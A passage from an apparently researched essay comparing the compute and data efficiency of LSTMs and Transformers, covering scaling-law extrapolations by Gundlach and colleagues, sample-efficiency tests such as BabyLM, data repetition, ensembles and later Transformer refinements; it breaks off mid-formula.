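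A fixed-size memory would produce this pattern. An LSTM can summarize the nine tokens before the tenth without losing much, but by the thousandth it has to fit 999 tokens into the same memory. Kaplan and colleagues also found that a Transformer's loss falls with position in the passage, and falls faster in larger models, so larger Transformers make better use of the same context. But *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* found that an LSTM's effective context did not grow with the model's size. If that is true of LSTMs in general, the Transformer's advantage should grow with scale.

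Because Kaplan and colleagues matched the models by size, their comparison doesn't show how much more compute an LSTM would need.

### Estimates from published results

People often cite a figure of about 60 times for the gain from LSTMs to Transformers. It seems to come from Hernandez and Brown (2020), who calculated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the Transformer matched Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, on English–French translation with 61 times less compute. Seq2Seq used LSTMs without attention, so the figure includes the benefit of adding attention to a recurrent translator and three years of other improvements. Hernandez and Brown calculated that the Transformer needed only 9 times less compute than GNMT, which combined LSTMs with attention.

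Gundlach and colleagues attribute the factor of 60 to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), but that paper only cites Hernandez and Brown's figure of 61, and its own estimate is much lower. Ho and colleagues collected published test results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 103 were Transformers, and fitted a scaling law that also allowed for yearly progress. In the first version of the paper, being a Transformer lowered a model's reducible loss by 4.6 per cent, equivalent to a factor of 7.2 in compute. The later conference version raised these figures to 5.4 per cent and 9.6. These small reductions in loss correspond to large factors in compute because loss falls very slowly with compute in their fit.

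This method can reveal little about whether the advantage grew with scale, because its formula gives Transformers and older models the same exponents. The estimated gain rises only from 8.4 at 10²² operations to 9.6 at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues also did not control for context length, and they note that tests with contexts longer than 1,000 tokens might show a larger advantage.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* puts the Transformer's advantage in training compute at 20 to 50 times, based on the figures that Vaswani and colleagues listed for their translation models and earlier ones. The lower end divides 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations by the base Transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸, and the upper end divides 1.2 × 10²¹ by the big Transformer's 2.3 × 10¹⁹. Both of the larger numbers are for ensembles of ConvS2S, a convolutional model, rather than an LSTM, and they include the compute of several models. Replacing the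 ensembles with a single GNMT model, which is an LSTM, gives a factor of about 7 for English–German and 6 for English–French. The Transformer also scored higher than GNMT in both cases, so the gain at equal quality would be somewhat larger.

| Source | Transformer compared with | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Seq2Seq (LSTMs without attention) | 61 |
| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT (LSTMs with attention) | 9 |
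| *Rethinking LLM Advancement* | Ensembles of convolutional networks | 20 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, first version | 127 older language models, mostly recurrent | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | The same models | 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) |

The estimates that involve recurrent networks with attention, or a broad mix of language models, fall between 6 and 10. All of them also reflect differences between the systems other than architecture, so they can't replace an experiment that trains both architectures on the same data.

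### Scaling laws for speech

Droppo and Elibol of Amazon ran such an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), using 23,000 hours of voice commands and questions recorded in people's homes. Their models received the sound as 100 short slices per second and had to predict roughly the next tenth of a second. Every model had the same input and output stages, with either LSTM or Transformer layers in between.

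They plotted loss throughout training for models of several sizes and fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each level of compute. Both architectures had the same irreducible loss, 0.306, but the exponent was 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the Transformers. Halving the reducible loss would therefore take 63.5 times as much compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times as much with a Transformer. With these exponents, the formula for compute-equivalent gain implies that the Transformer's gain grows by a factor of about 1.4 with every tenfold increase in compute.

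LSTMs were better than Transformers in small speech models, so a researcher who had tested only at that size would have kept the LSTM. Droppo and Elibol expected Transformers to overtake LSTMs as the models grew, if the trends continued.

Droppo and Elibol describe a single learning-rate schedule for both architectures at all sizes, which may have distorted the exponents. The exponents also do not carry over to text, which has a different loss.

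### The experiment on language models

Gundlach and colleagues made the most direct comparison on text. They trained Transformers and LSTMs on C4, a large collection of web pages, with the same tokenizer. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Each model processed 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual compute-optimal number, so that training would not stop before the model reached its most efficient point. By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train and the largest LSTM about 10¹⁷.

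The LSTMs had a single layer and mostly used the settings that Melis and colleagues recommended in 2017, including a forget-gate bias of 1. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, which did worse at every size and had a smaller exponent. They left out dropout because overfitting is rarely a problem when a model sees each text only once. Removing dropout from a small LSTM lowered its loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

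They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. At each of 11 widths, from 32 to 256 numbers per vector, they made short trial runs with eight learning rates and estimated the best one from a curve through the results. They then fitted a formula to these estimates and used it to set the learning rate for every model in the main experiment.

For each architecture, they took the lowest loss that any model had reached at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law from 10¹⁶ operations upwards. The results were

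LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

This Transformer included several refinements introduced after 2017. A version without them had an exponent of 0.089, so the early design already accounted for most of the difference from the LSTM.

At a loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the irreducible loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. Language models at these losses are weak, with perplexities of about 200 and 81.

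The figures of 7.9 and 29 both come from the fitted lines. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs at a loss of 5.3, they found a gap of 5.9 instead of 7.9. The figure of 29 involves some extrapolation, because the LSTM formula reaches a loss of 4.4 only at around 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, several times the compute of the largest LSTM run. At 10¹⁷ operations, near the end of the LSTM data, the formulas give a gap of roughly 15.

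### Extending the lines to 2017 and 2023

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain for real language models by extending the two lines to the compute budgets of notable models. Those budgets grew by a factor of 4.1 per year and reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations in 2023. They put the Transformer's gain at about 77-fold for 2017 budgets, and the gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers at 352-fold for 2023 budgets.

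Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 352 is based on the assumption that Transformer developers divided compute between model size and data as Kaplan and colleagues had recommended, with most of any increase going to model size. Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that this gave models too little data, and Gundlach and colleagues count the correction as a separate 3.7-fold gain. But they already assume the best division for the LSTM, so a comparison that treats both architectures alike has to multiply the two gains, which gives about 1,309.

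The table shows what the extrapolation implies for the LSTM. Its compute values are approximate and come from the fitted formulas, the growth in budgets and the reported gains.

| Point of comparison | Transformer compute (FLOPs) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOPs) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 29 |
| Budget of 2017 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 77 |
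| Budget of 2023, best division for both | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,309 |

Some larger numbers in circulation come from earlier versions of the paper. They overstate the Transformer's contribution because they are totals for all the innovations the paper covers, including mixtures of experts. The total is 3,360 in the latest version and 6,930 in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. A newsletter from Epoch AI quotes a still earlier total of more than 20,000.

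### How reliable is the extrapolation?

Epoch AI's newsletter criticizes the paper for extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM extrapolation spans more than eight. The largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ operations, and the figure of 1,309 depends on the loss an LSTM would reach with 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Over such a wide range of compute, a small error in the exponent has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues varied the 0.026 difference between the two exponents by a quarter in each direction, keeping the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. Their total of 3,360 then ranged from 485 to 35,860. If the other parts of the total stay the same, the 352 for the switch to early Transformers could be from about 50 to 3,800. Varying the irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the result only slightly.

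The statistical uncertainty of the LSTM exponent is only 0.001, but this measures only the scatter of the points around the line. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from tuning. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. Their search covered only the learning rate and stopped at a width of 256. The largest LSTM had a width of 384, so the widest LSTMs used learning rates extrapolated from smaller ones. Melis and colleagues got a large improvement from retuning an LSTM, so better tuning could make a large difference here too.

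Another problem is that the Transformers became deeper as they grew while the LSTMs only became wider, so the fitted exponents depend on how the models were enlarged as well as on their architecture. The largest LSTM has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, so the table that converts tokens into vectors takes up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. In the largest Transformer, about 16 million of the 29 million parameters are in its 16 layers.

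The trial with two layers showed that a single layer was the right choice at the sizes tested. But Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs did best with one layer for every 256 units of width, which would mean 16 layers at a width of 4,096. The line extended to 2023 budgets is therefore for a huge single-layer LSTM, which a competent developer would probably not have built. A deeper LSTM with the layer normalization and shortcut connections that Droppo and Elibol used might have followed a better line.

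Two other choices affect the gap in opposite directions. All the models read passages of only 128 tokens, which hides most of the Transformer's advantage on distant context. But training passed the LSTM's gradient back through only 32 steps, while the Transformer's could reach across the whole passage, so it was harder for the LSTM to learn long-range patterns within a passage.

Gundlach and colleagues also excluded newer recurrent designs, such as the GRU and xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM. Danieli and colleagues' redesigned LSTM slightly outperformed a Transformer at about seven billion parameters, which would be very surprising if recurrence itself made models several hundred times less efficient at large scale. The extrapolated gap therefore applies at most to the plain LSTM of 2017.

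There is reasonable evidence that the Transformer's advantage over that LSTM grew with scale. Experiments on speech and on text both found a steeper line for the Transformer, and Kaplan and colleagues' results on late tokens suggest a reason. The rate of growth is much less certain. For each tenfold increase in compute, the advantage grows by a factor of 1.4 according to the speech exponents and nearly 2 according to the text exponents. Over eight orders of magnitude, it would grow by a factor of about 15 at the speech rate and about 170 at the text rate.

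### Data, compute and hardware speed

Kaplan and colleagues came closest to measuring how many more tokens an LSTM needs than a Transformer of the same size, but none of these experiments measured it directly. Under their standard settings, every model processed about 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the dataset. With the same data and parameter count, the Transformers reached a lower loss than the LSTMs on tokens late in the context, which is an advantage in sample efficiency. They had no such advantage on early tokens.

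Gundlach and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much more data an LSTM needs than a Transformer. If both architectures work best with the same number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, because a larger budget increases the model and the data in equal proportion. An LSTM that needs 7.9 times as much compute then needs √7.9, or 2.8, times as much data, and the rest of the extra compute comes from a model that is 2.8 times larger. The data factor is 5.4 for the compute gap of 29 and about 36 for the extrapolated gap of 1,309. These factors change if LSTMs work best with a different ratio of tokens to parameters.

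Ho and colleagues' statistical model attributes nearly all algorithmic progress to better use of data and almost none to better use of parameters. In their comparison of a 2016 LSTM with a 2018 Transformer, data efficiency accounts for about 18 per cent of the improvement and greater model size for most of the rest. However, they can't tell whether a gain in data efficiency came from an algorithm that learns more from its data or from higher-quality data, and they present the percentages only as an illustration.

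Translation results are evidence against a large gain in sample efficiency. RNMT+, the LSTM translator with attention, needed about as many passes through the data as the Transformer. Bansal and colleagues (2022), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, also found that architecture made little difference to the exponent describing how translation models improve with more data. These results suggest that whatever sample efficiency the Transformer gained came more from attention than from removing recurrence, and that the reduction in data needed may not grow with scale even if the reduction in compute does.

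Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than training time, so their figures leave out the Transformer's faster training on parallel hardware. If the difference in GPU speed between RNMT+ and the Transformer applied here too, a 7.9-fold gain in operations would become a nearly 15-fold gain in GPU time. The same adjustment would be wrong for the range of 20 to 50, because Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute from training time, which already includes some of the difference in speed.

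## Why judge a new architecture by sample efficiency?

Developers can buy much more compute every year but not much more human writing, so a design that learns more from the same text would ease a growing data shortage. This is the main reason to judge a successor to the Transformer by sample efficiency. But the Transformer succeeded in large part because it trained fast, and developers can improve sample efficiency severalfold without changing the architecture.

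### The case for the test

Kim and colleagues estimate that the compute used for pretraining, the initial training on general text, grows fourfold per year, while the supply of web text grows by 3 per cent. In compute-optimal training, text should grow with the square root of compute, so it should double every year. After five years, developers would want 32 times as much text but have about 16 per cent more. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that some kinds of data are already very scarce, including good code, mathematical and medical text, and text in languages other than English.

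Other measures of progress can improve even when models learn no more from each token. For example, engineers can speed up a training run by using less precise numbers or shorter passages. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the usual ways to train on a small compute budget.

Targeted training data can raise benchmark scores without any change in architecture. In a comparison by Kim and colleagues, further training on 73 billion tokens of mathematical text raised Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, from 24 to 39 per cent on average across three mathematics tests. If a company introduced a new architecture and new data together, outsiders could easily credit the wrong one. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), better data plausibly accounts for a large part of the efficiency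 gains measured in language models.

Sample efficiency is also closer to what people mean by a better learner. Forethought points out that a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. A more sample-efficient algorithm could therefore help with many tasks, especially those with few written examples, such as judging which research to pursue.

### The case against it

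Until recently, developers were mostly short of compute rather than text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. It would hardly have used so much text if text had been its scarcest resource.

Overtraining of this kind makes sense for a heavily used model. Running a model takes a third as much compute per token as training it, so running uses more total compute than training once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3 8B, that threshold is 45 trillion tokens, or 45 billion requests of 1,000 tokens each. A new design that needed half as many training tokens but twice as much compute per token would take the same compute to train as the old one and twice as much to run.

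An architecture can also matter because it makes large training runs practical. RNMT+, an LSTM translation model with attention, needed about as many passes through its data as the Transformer but nearly twice as much GPU time. A researcher who measured only data would have missed this difference.

Developers may also find ways around a shortage of text. Forethought argues that a limited supply of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but that newer techniques kept up the overall pace. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

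Compute is growing faster than the supply of text, so the argument that compute is the scarcer resource gets weaker each year. The arguments about running cost and parallel training still hold. An architecture that learned twice as much from each token but could not process trillions of them in a reasonable time would not replace the Transformer.

### Adding numbers and copying strings

Small artificial tasks can produce enormous differences in sample efficiency, in either direction. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) studies state tracking, which means updating a record as new information arrives. In one task, a model reads numbers from 0 to 4 and adds them up, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. For the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.

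Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the fewest training examples each architecture needed to learn the task. They tried three learning rates and five random starting points for every training set size, and the study took over 200,000 training runs. The table shows how many examples were needed for sequences of up to 20 numbers.

| What the model had to produce | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
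| The running total at each number, while reading | 2,000,000 | 80 |
| All the running totals, after reading the whole sequence | 1,700 | 68,100 |

In the first format, the LSTM needed 25,000 times fewer examples than the Transformer. It can learn a single rule for updating a stored total and apply it at every step. In the second format, the Transformer needed 40 times fewer examples. It can look back at each number, while the LSTM has to reconstruct the whole sequence from its fixed-size memory. When each architecture uses the format that suits it better, the LSTM still needs only about a twentieth as many examples as the Transformer.

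When the models had to give only the final answer, the Transformer did much worse. An LSTM learned from 64 examples to tell whether a sequence of up to 20 zeros and ones had an odd or even sum. The Transformer failed to learn this even with the largest training set.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that Transformers learn a largely separate solution for each sequence length. In the second format, one Transformer that handled every length up to 10 needed about 3.6 times as many examples as nine Transformers that each handled one length. LSTMs reused what they learned at one length for the others, at least when they produced the totals while reading or gave only the final answer.

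Similarly, *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2025) found that simple recurrent networks and LSTMs often beat Transformers at recognizing strings from 18 artificial languages. But in the copying experiment by Jelassi and colleagues, Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model. A researcher could therefore make either architecture look far more sample-efficient by choosing the task. Ordinary text requires both updating stored information and recalling it exactly, and none of these experiments measured how much it requires of each.

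### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organizers test the models on grammar and language understanding. They chose the larger limit because children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, which adds up to less than 100 million by the start of adolescence.

The winning entries in the first challenge, held in 2023, used LTG-BERT, a Transformer that combines several later refinements. Warstadt and colleagues report that it outperformed Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried curriculum learning, presenting the training text in a planned order such as easy to hard, but it rarely helped.

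The first challenge did not count repeated passes over the text against the word limit. In 2024, entries with more passes did better, which favoured teams with more compute. For 2025, the organizers therefore capped the total number of words processed, including repeats, at 100 million in the 10-million-word track and one billion in the others (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). The cap does not limit the number of operations per word, so a looped Transformer can still use extra compute. The 2026 challenge kept both word limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

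Charpentier and colleagues conclude that the best approaches in 2025 changed the architecture or the training objective, which is what the model has to predict. The scores suggest that the objective and smaller design details can matter a great deal. In the 100-million-word track, the winning entry on language tasks scored 58.4, and an ordinary GPT-2 model scored 55.4. GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, scored up to 63.0 when the organizers retrained it as a baseline. GPT-BERT and GPT-2 are both Transformers, but GPT-BERT learns to fill in hidden words as well as to predict the next one. Better tuning might have closed some of the gap between them, since the organizers describe their GPT-2 as naively trained.

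### Would a small-data test have favoured the Transformer in 2017?

In *BabyHGRN*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024) ran something close to this test by training five architectures, including HGRN2, a recent linear RNN, on BabyLM's 10 million words. They trained each for five passes over the data at four learning rates and kept the best result. They evaluated the models on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can tell which of two sentences is grammatical, on its supplement, which has similar tests, and on EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the world. Guessing scores about 50 per cent on BLiMP and EWoK.

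| Architecture | Parameters | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | EWoK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 300 million | 62.3 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 54.8 |
| Transformer | 360 million | 62.6 | 54.9 | 50.5 | 56.0 |
| Mamba | 350 million | 64.4 | 55.4 | 50.4 | 56.7 |
| xLSTM | 340 million | 64.7 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| HGRN2 | 360 million | 67.1 | 55.7 | 49.9 | 57.5 |

The Transformer beat the LSTM by 1.2 points on average but by only 0.4 on the main grammar test, and no model learned anything measurable about the world. The Transformer also used the design of Meta's Llama models, which includes refinements made after 2017. These results would have given a researcher in 2017 little reason to abandon LSTMs. The translation results would have given no reason either, and the LSTM was ahead in small speech models.

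A test based on loss would have been more informative. Gundlach and colleagues trained their small models on between about 60 million and 1.2 billion tokens of web text, and at a loss of 5.3 the Transformer's lead was already equivalent to roughly 2.8 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens, which suggests that the difference would have been larger on long passages. So a researcher who measured loss on long web texts at several sizes would probably have chosen the Transformer, while one who trained on 10 million words and used a grammar test might have chosen either.

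Tests on very small datasets also miss abilities that appear only with more training. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, depends on attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that these heads develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Ten passes over BabyLM's larger dataset come to about 1.4 billion tokens, so the competition can't measure this ability well in any architecture.

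### Repeating the data

The simplest way to get more from a fixed amount of text is to train on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 Transformers to find out how much this helps. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size for one pass over 178 billion. The two runs took the same compute, and the first model's final loss was only 0.5 per cent higher. Repetition therefore cut the distinct text needed by nearly a factor of four.

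They summarized their results with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, then

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R\* at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the distinct text, sixteen are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times. The gains also take more and more compute. With 100 million tokens, the lowest loss they reached took around 7,000 times as much compute as the compute-optimal single pass.

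More recent measurements are less favourable to heavy repetition. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared Transformers trained on repeated text with ones trained on fresh text, using models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Some heavily repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, which is impossible under the 2023 formula.

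Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repetition, compared with fresh text at equal compute, grows almost in proportion to

z = (R_total − 1)·N/U

Here R_total is the number of passes and N is the total number of parameters. At the same number of passes over the same text, doubling a model's size therefore roughly doubles the harm from repetition. With the amount of distinct text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with two billion. A test that gives two architectures of different sizes the same number of passes can favour one of them for reasons unrelated to how well it learns.

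The order of repetition matters too. Repeating each part of the text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repetitions over the whole run.

### Regularization and ensembles

Stronger regularization lets a model gain more from repeated text. Kim and colleagues, for example, penalized large parameter values to limit overfitting. Their baseline already repeated its 200 million tokens as often as was useful, yet a regularized model with 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the baseline would have with 2.09 times as much data. They estimate a factor of 2.29 for an infinitely large model.

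An ensemble of five such models raised the factor to 3.75, the largest gain measured without extrapolating to infinite size. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the estimated performance of a single infinitely large model. A possible explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns in the data, and separately trained models learn different ones.

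Five models of this size have seven billion parameters in total, about 700 times the compute-optimal number for 200 million tokens, but developers don't have to run all five after training. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of that size on that text mixed with the original data. The new model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. This process, known as distillation, removes much of the objection that sample-efficient models take a lot of compute to run.

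They also tested these methods on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 per cent on average, slightly above the 39.2 per cent from ordinary training on all 73 billion. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of it came from correcting the original training settings. On the same 4 billion tokens, processing fewer examples at each training step alone raised a single model's score from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

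Other groups have added to these methods. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) improves data efficiency by randomly hiding parts of the input during training, but needs more compute. *q0* (2026) builds its ensemble from snapshots of a single training run instead of training every member from scratch. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes the Slowrun benchmark, which fixes the training data at 100 million tokens of web text and leaves compute essentially unlimited. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched the performance that would normally take a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

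For comparison, the hybrid model of Merrill and colleagues reached the Transformer's loss with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a factor of about 1.5. The two kinds of result are not directly comparable because the hybrid was trained at a far larger scale and saved compute as well as data. But if someone reports that a new architecture is twice as sample-efficient as a Transformer trained in a single pass with standard regularization, changes to the training method could explain the whole difference.

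### What a fair comparison has to control

A fair comparison trains both architectures on the same distinct text, tokenized the same way. Otherwise, a gain from better text can be mistaken for a gain from the architecture. When Haller and colleagues replaced BabyLM's 100 million words with their own selection of the same size, their HGRN2 model's BLiMP score rose from 69.4 to 72.9, a larger gain than most differences between architectures in their earlier comparison.

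They also need the same compute, including the extra operations for repeated passes, loops and every member of an ensemble. The best model size and number of passes may differ between architectures, so each should have its own within the shared budget. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* does this for training methods, searching for the best model size separately for each method and budget. It compares the methods both when text is scarce and when it is plentiful.

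Equal tuning is harder to guarantee, because researchers have been learning which settings suit a Transformer since 2017. Warstadt and colleagues mention that even BERT, a widely used Transformer from 2018, may have had a poorly chosen setting for years, although hundreds or thousands of papers used its training method. A new architecture therefore needs a search for good settings at least as thorough as the Transformer's, and the Transformer needs the best regularization and number of passes over the data now known, rather than the defaults.

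Finally, the comparison has to cover several scales. Kim and colleagues fitted scaling laws to datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and found nearly the same exponent, 0.23 to 0.24, for the ordinary recipe and for their improved ones. Regularization and ensembles therefore seem to save a constant proportion of the data. If a new architecture saved a steadily larger proportion as the dataset grew, these methods would be a much less likely explanation. At least some of the runs should use more than 5 billion tokens, so that in-context learning has time to develop.

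## How much have architectural changes added since 2017?

Most changes to the Transformer improve training efficiency by less than a factor of two when researchers test them one at a time. Published tallies put the combined gain since 2017 or 2018 at about 3 to 10 times, which includes some improvements that aren't architectural. The true figure could be higher, because most of the experiments were small and the most important change, the mixture of experts, appears to save more as compute grows.

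### Early tests of modified Transformers

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many of these changes in one codebase at Google and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. They trained every model on about 34 billion tokens of web text with nearly the same settings.

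Most of the changes did not help. The standard model finished with a loss of 1.838. The Evolved Transformer, which came from a computer search, finished at 1.863, and two designs that replaced self-attention with convolution finished at 1.989 and 2.047.

Some small changes did help. SwiGLU, a different nonlinear function for the two-step network in each layer, lowered the loss to 1.789 without slowing training. Other successful changes added parameters or computation. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts with 1.1 billion parameters, reached 1.758 with about the same compute per step as the standard model. Researchers had developed several of the remaining successful changes in the same codebase, which suggests that whether a change helps can depend on details of the software.

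Faulty reimplementations could have explained the failures, so Narang and colleagues contacted the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the reimplementations were correct. Unsuitable settings are harder to rule out. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, an early looped Transformer. Only two did better than the first attempt, and the best still had a loss of 2.265 early in training, against 2.182 for the standard model. That is a fair test of the Universal Transformer, but the LSTM improved a lot after retuning, so the other designs might too.

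These models were all of similar size, but Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters (*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, 2022). The table shows the loss for five of them. The standard Transformer has 16 million parameters at the smallest size and 2.9 billion at the largest.

| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
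| Standard Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer did slightly better than the standard Transformer at the smallest size and clearly worse at the largest. Performer, whose attention compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text, gained half as much as the standard Transformer between the base and large sizes. The mixture of softmaxes, which combines several sets of next-token probabilities, had a lower loss than the standard model at every size, but its largest version used about 75 per cent more compute. The standard Transformer improved fastest with scale of all ten architectures, although it did not always have the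 lowest loss.

A lower loss didn't guarantee better test results either. ALBERT is a Transformer that shares parameters between layers. As it grew from small to large, its loss fell from 2.36 to 2.20, but its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, dropped from 73.7 to 62.9.

Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps regardless of size, and they warn that they scaled up their largest Switch Transformer badly, so their slopes are rough. Both studies are also several years old. They can explain why developers kept the 2017 design, but they can't rule out that better designs have appeared since.

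### Reverting the refinements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute the successful refinements save. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and tried at least three learning rates for each version. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
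|---|---|---|
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17 |
| Sine and cosine position values | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization after each part of a layer | Normalization before each part | 1.87 |
| Layer normalization | RMSNorm, a simplified version | 1.09 |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Less than 1.05 |
| SGD optimizer | AdamW optimizer | 1.67 |

Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score between two tokens reflects the distance between them. The gain from it probably depends on text length, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* put it at 1.7 instead of 1.44. The last two rows concern the training method, not the architecture. The optimizer row also doesn't show progress since 2017, because Vaswani and colleagues already used Adam, which performed almost the same as AdamW in these tests.

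Multiplying the separate gains overstates what the changes achieve together. Gundlach and colleagues built an early-style Transformer by reverting the activation, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once. When the single-component gains are multiplied, the predicted efficiency gain of the modern version over this one is 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. With the step from the LSTM included, the predicted gain is 21.7 times and the measured gain is 7.9 times.

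They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, and the test would then exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, an old component may perform worse in a modern Transformer than in the model it came from.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to many training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual runs instead, they got 2.7 and 5.9. The gain of 2.7 is only about a quarter below the prediction of 3.55, while 1.33 is almost two thirds below it.

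In their accounting for 2023 budgets, changes since the early Transformer give a total factor of 2.6, apart from the correction to model size described below. This combines the 1.33 with a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, which they took from earlier studies. They treat the 1.33 as constant as compute grows because the early and modern Transformers had nearly equal scaling exponents, 0.089 and 0.093. If even that small difference were real, the 1.33 would double between the compute used in these experiments and a 2023 budget.

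The apparent rate of progress also depends on the starting point. In their projection, a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer's gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent per year because compute budgets keep growing, while its gain over a standard Transformer stays constant at a factor of 2.

### The correction to model size

One of the larger gains since 2017 required no change to the network. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues corrected advice published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, which had led people to train models that were too large for their training data. Later work traced the mistake to running small experiments, not counting the parameters that convert tokens into vectors, and using a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

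Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake by putting Kaplan and colleagues' recommended sizes into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss. The recommendations, with compute C in FLOPs, are

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73

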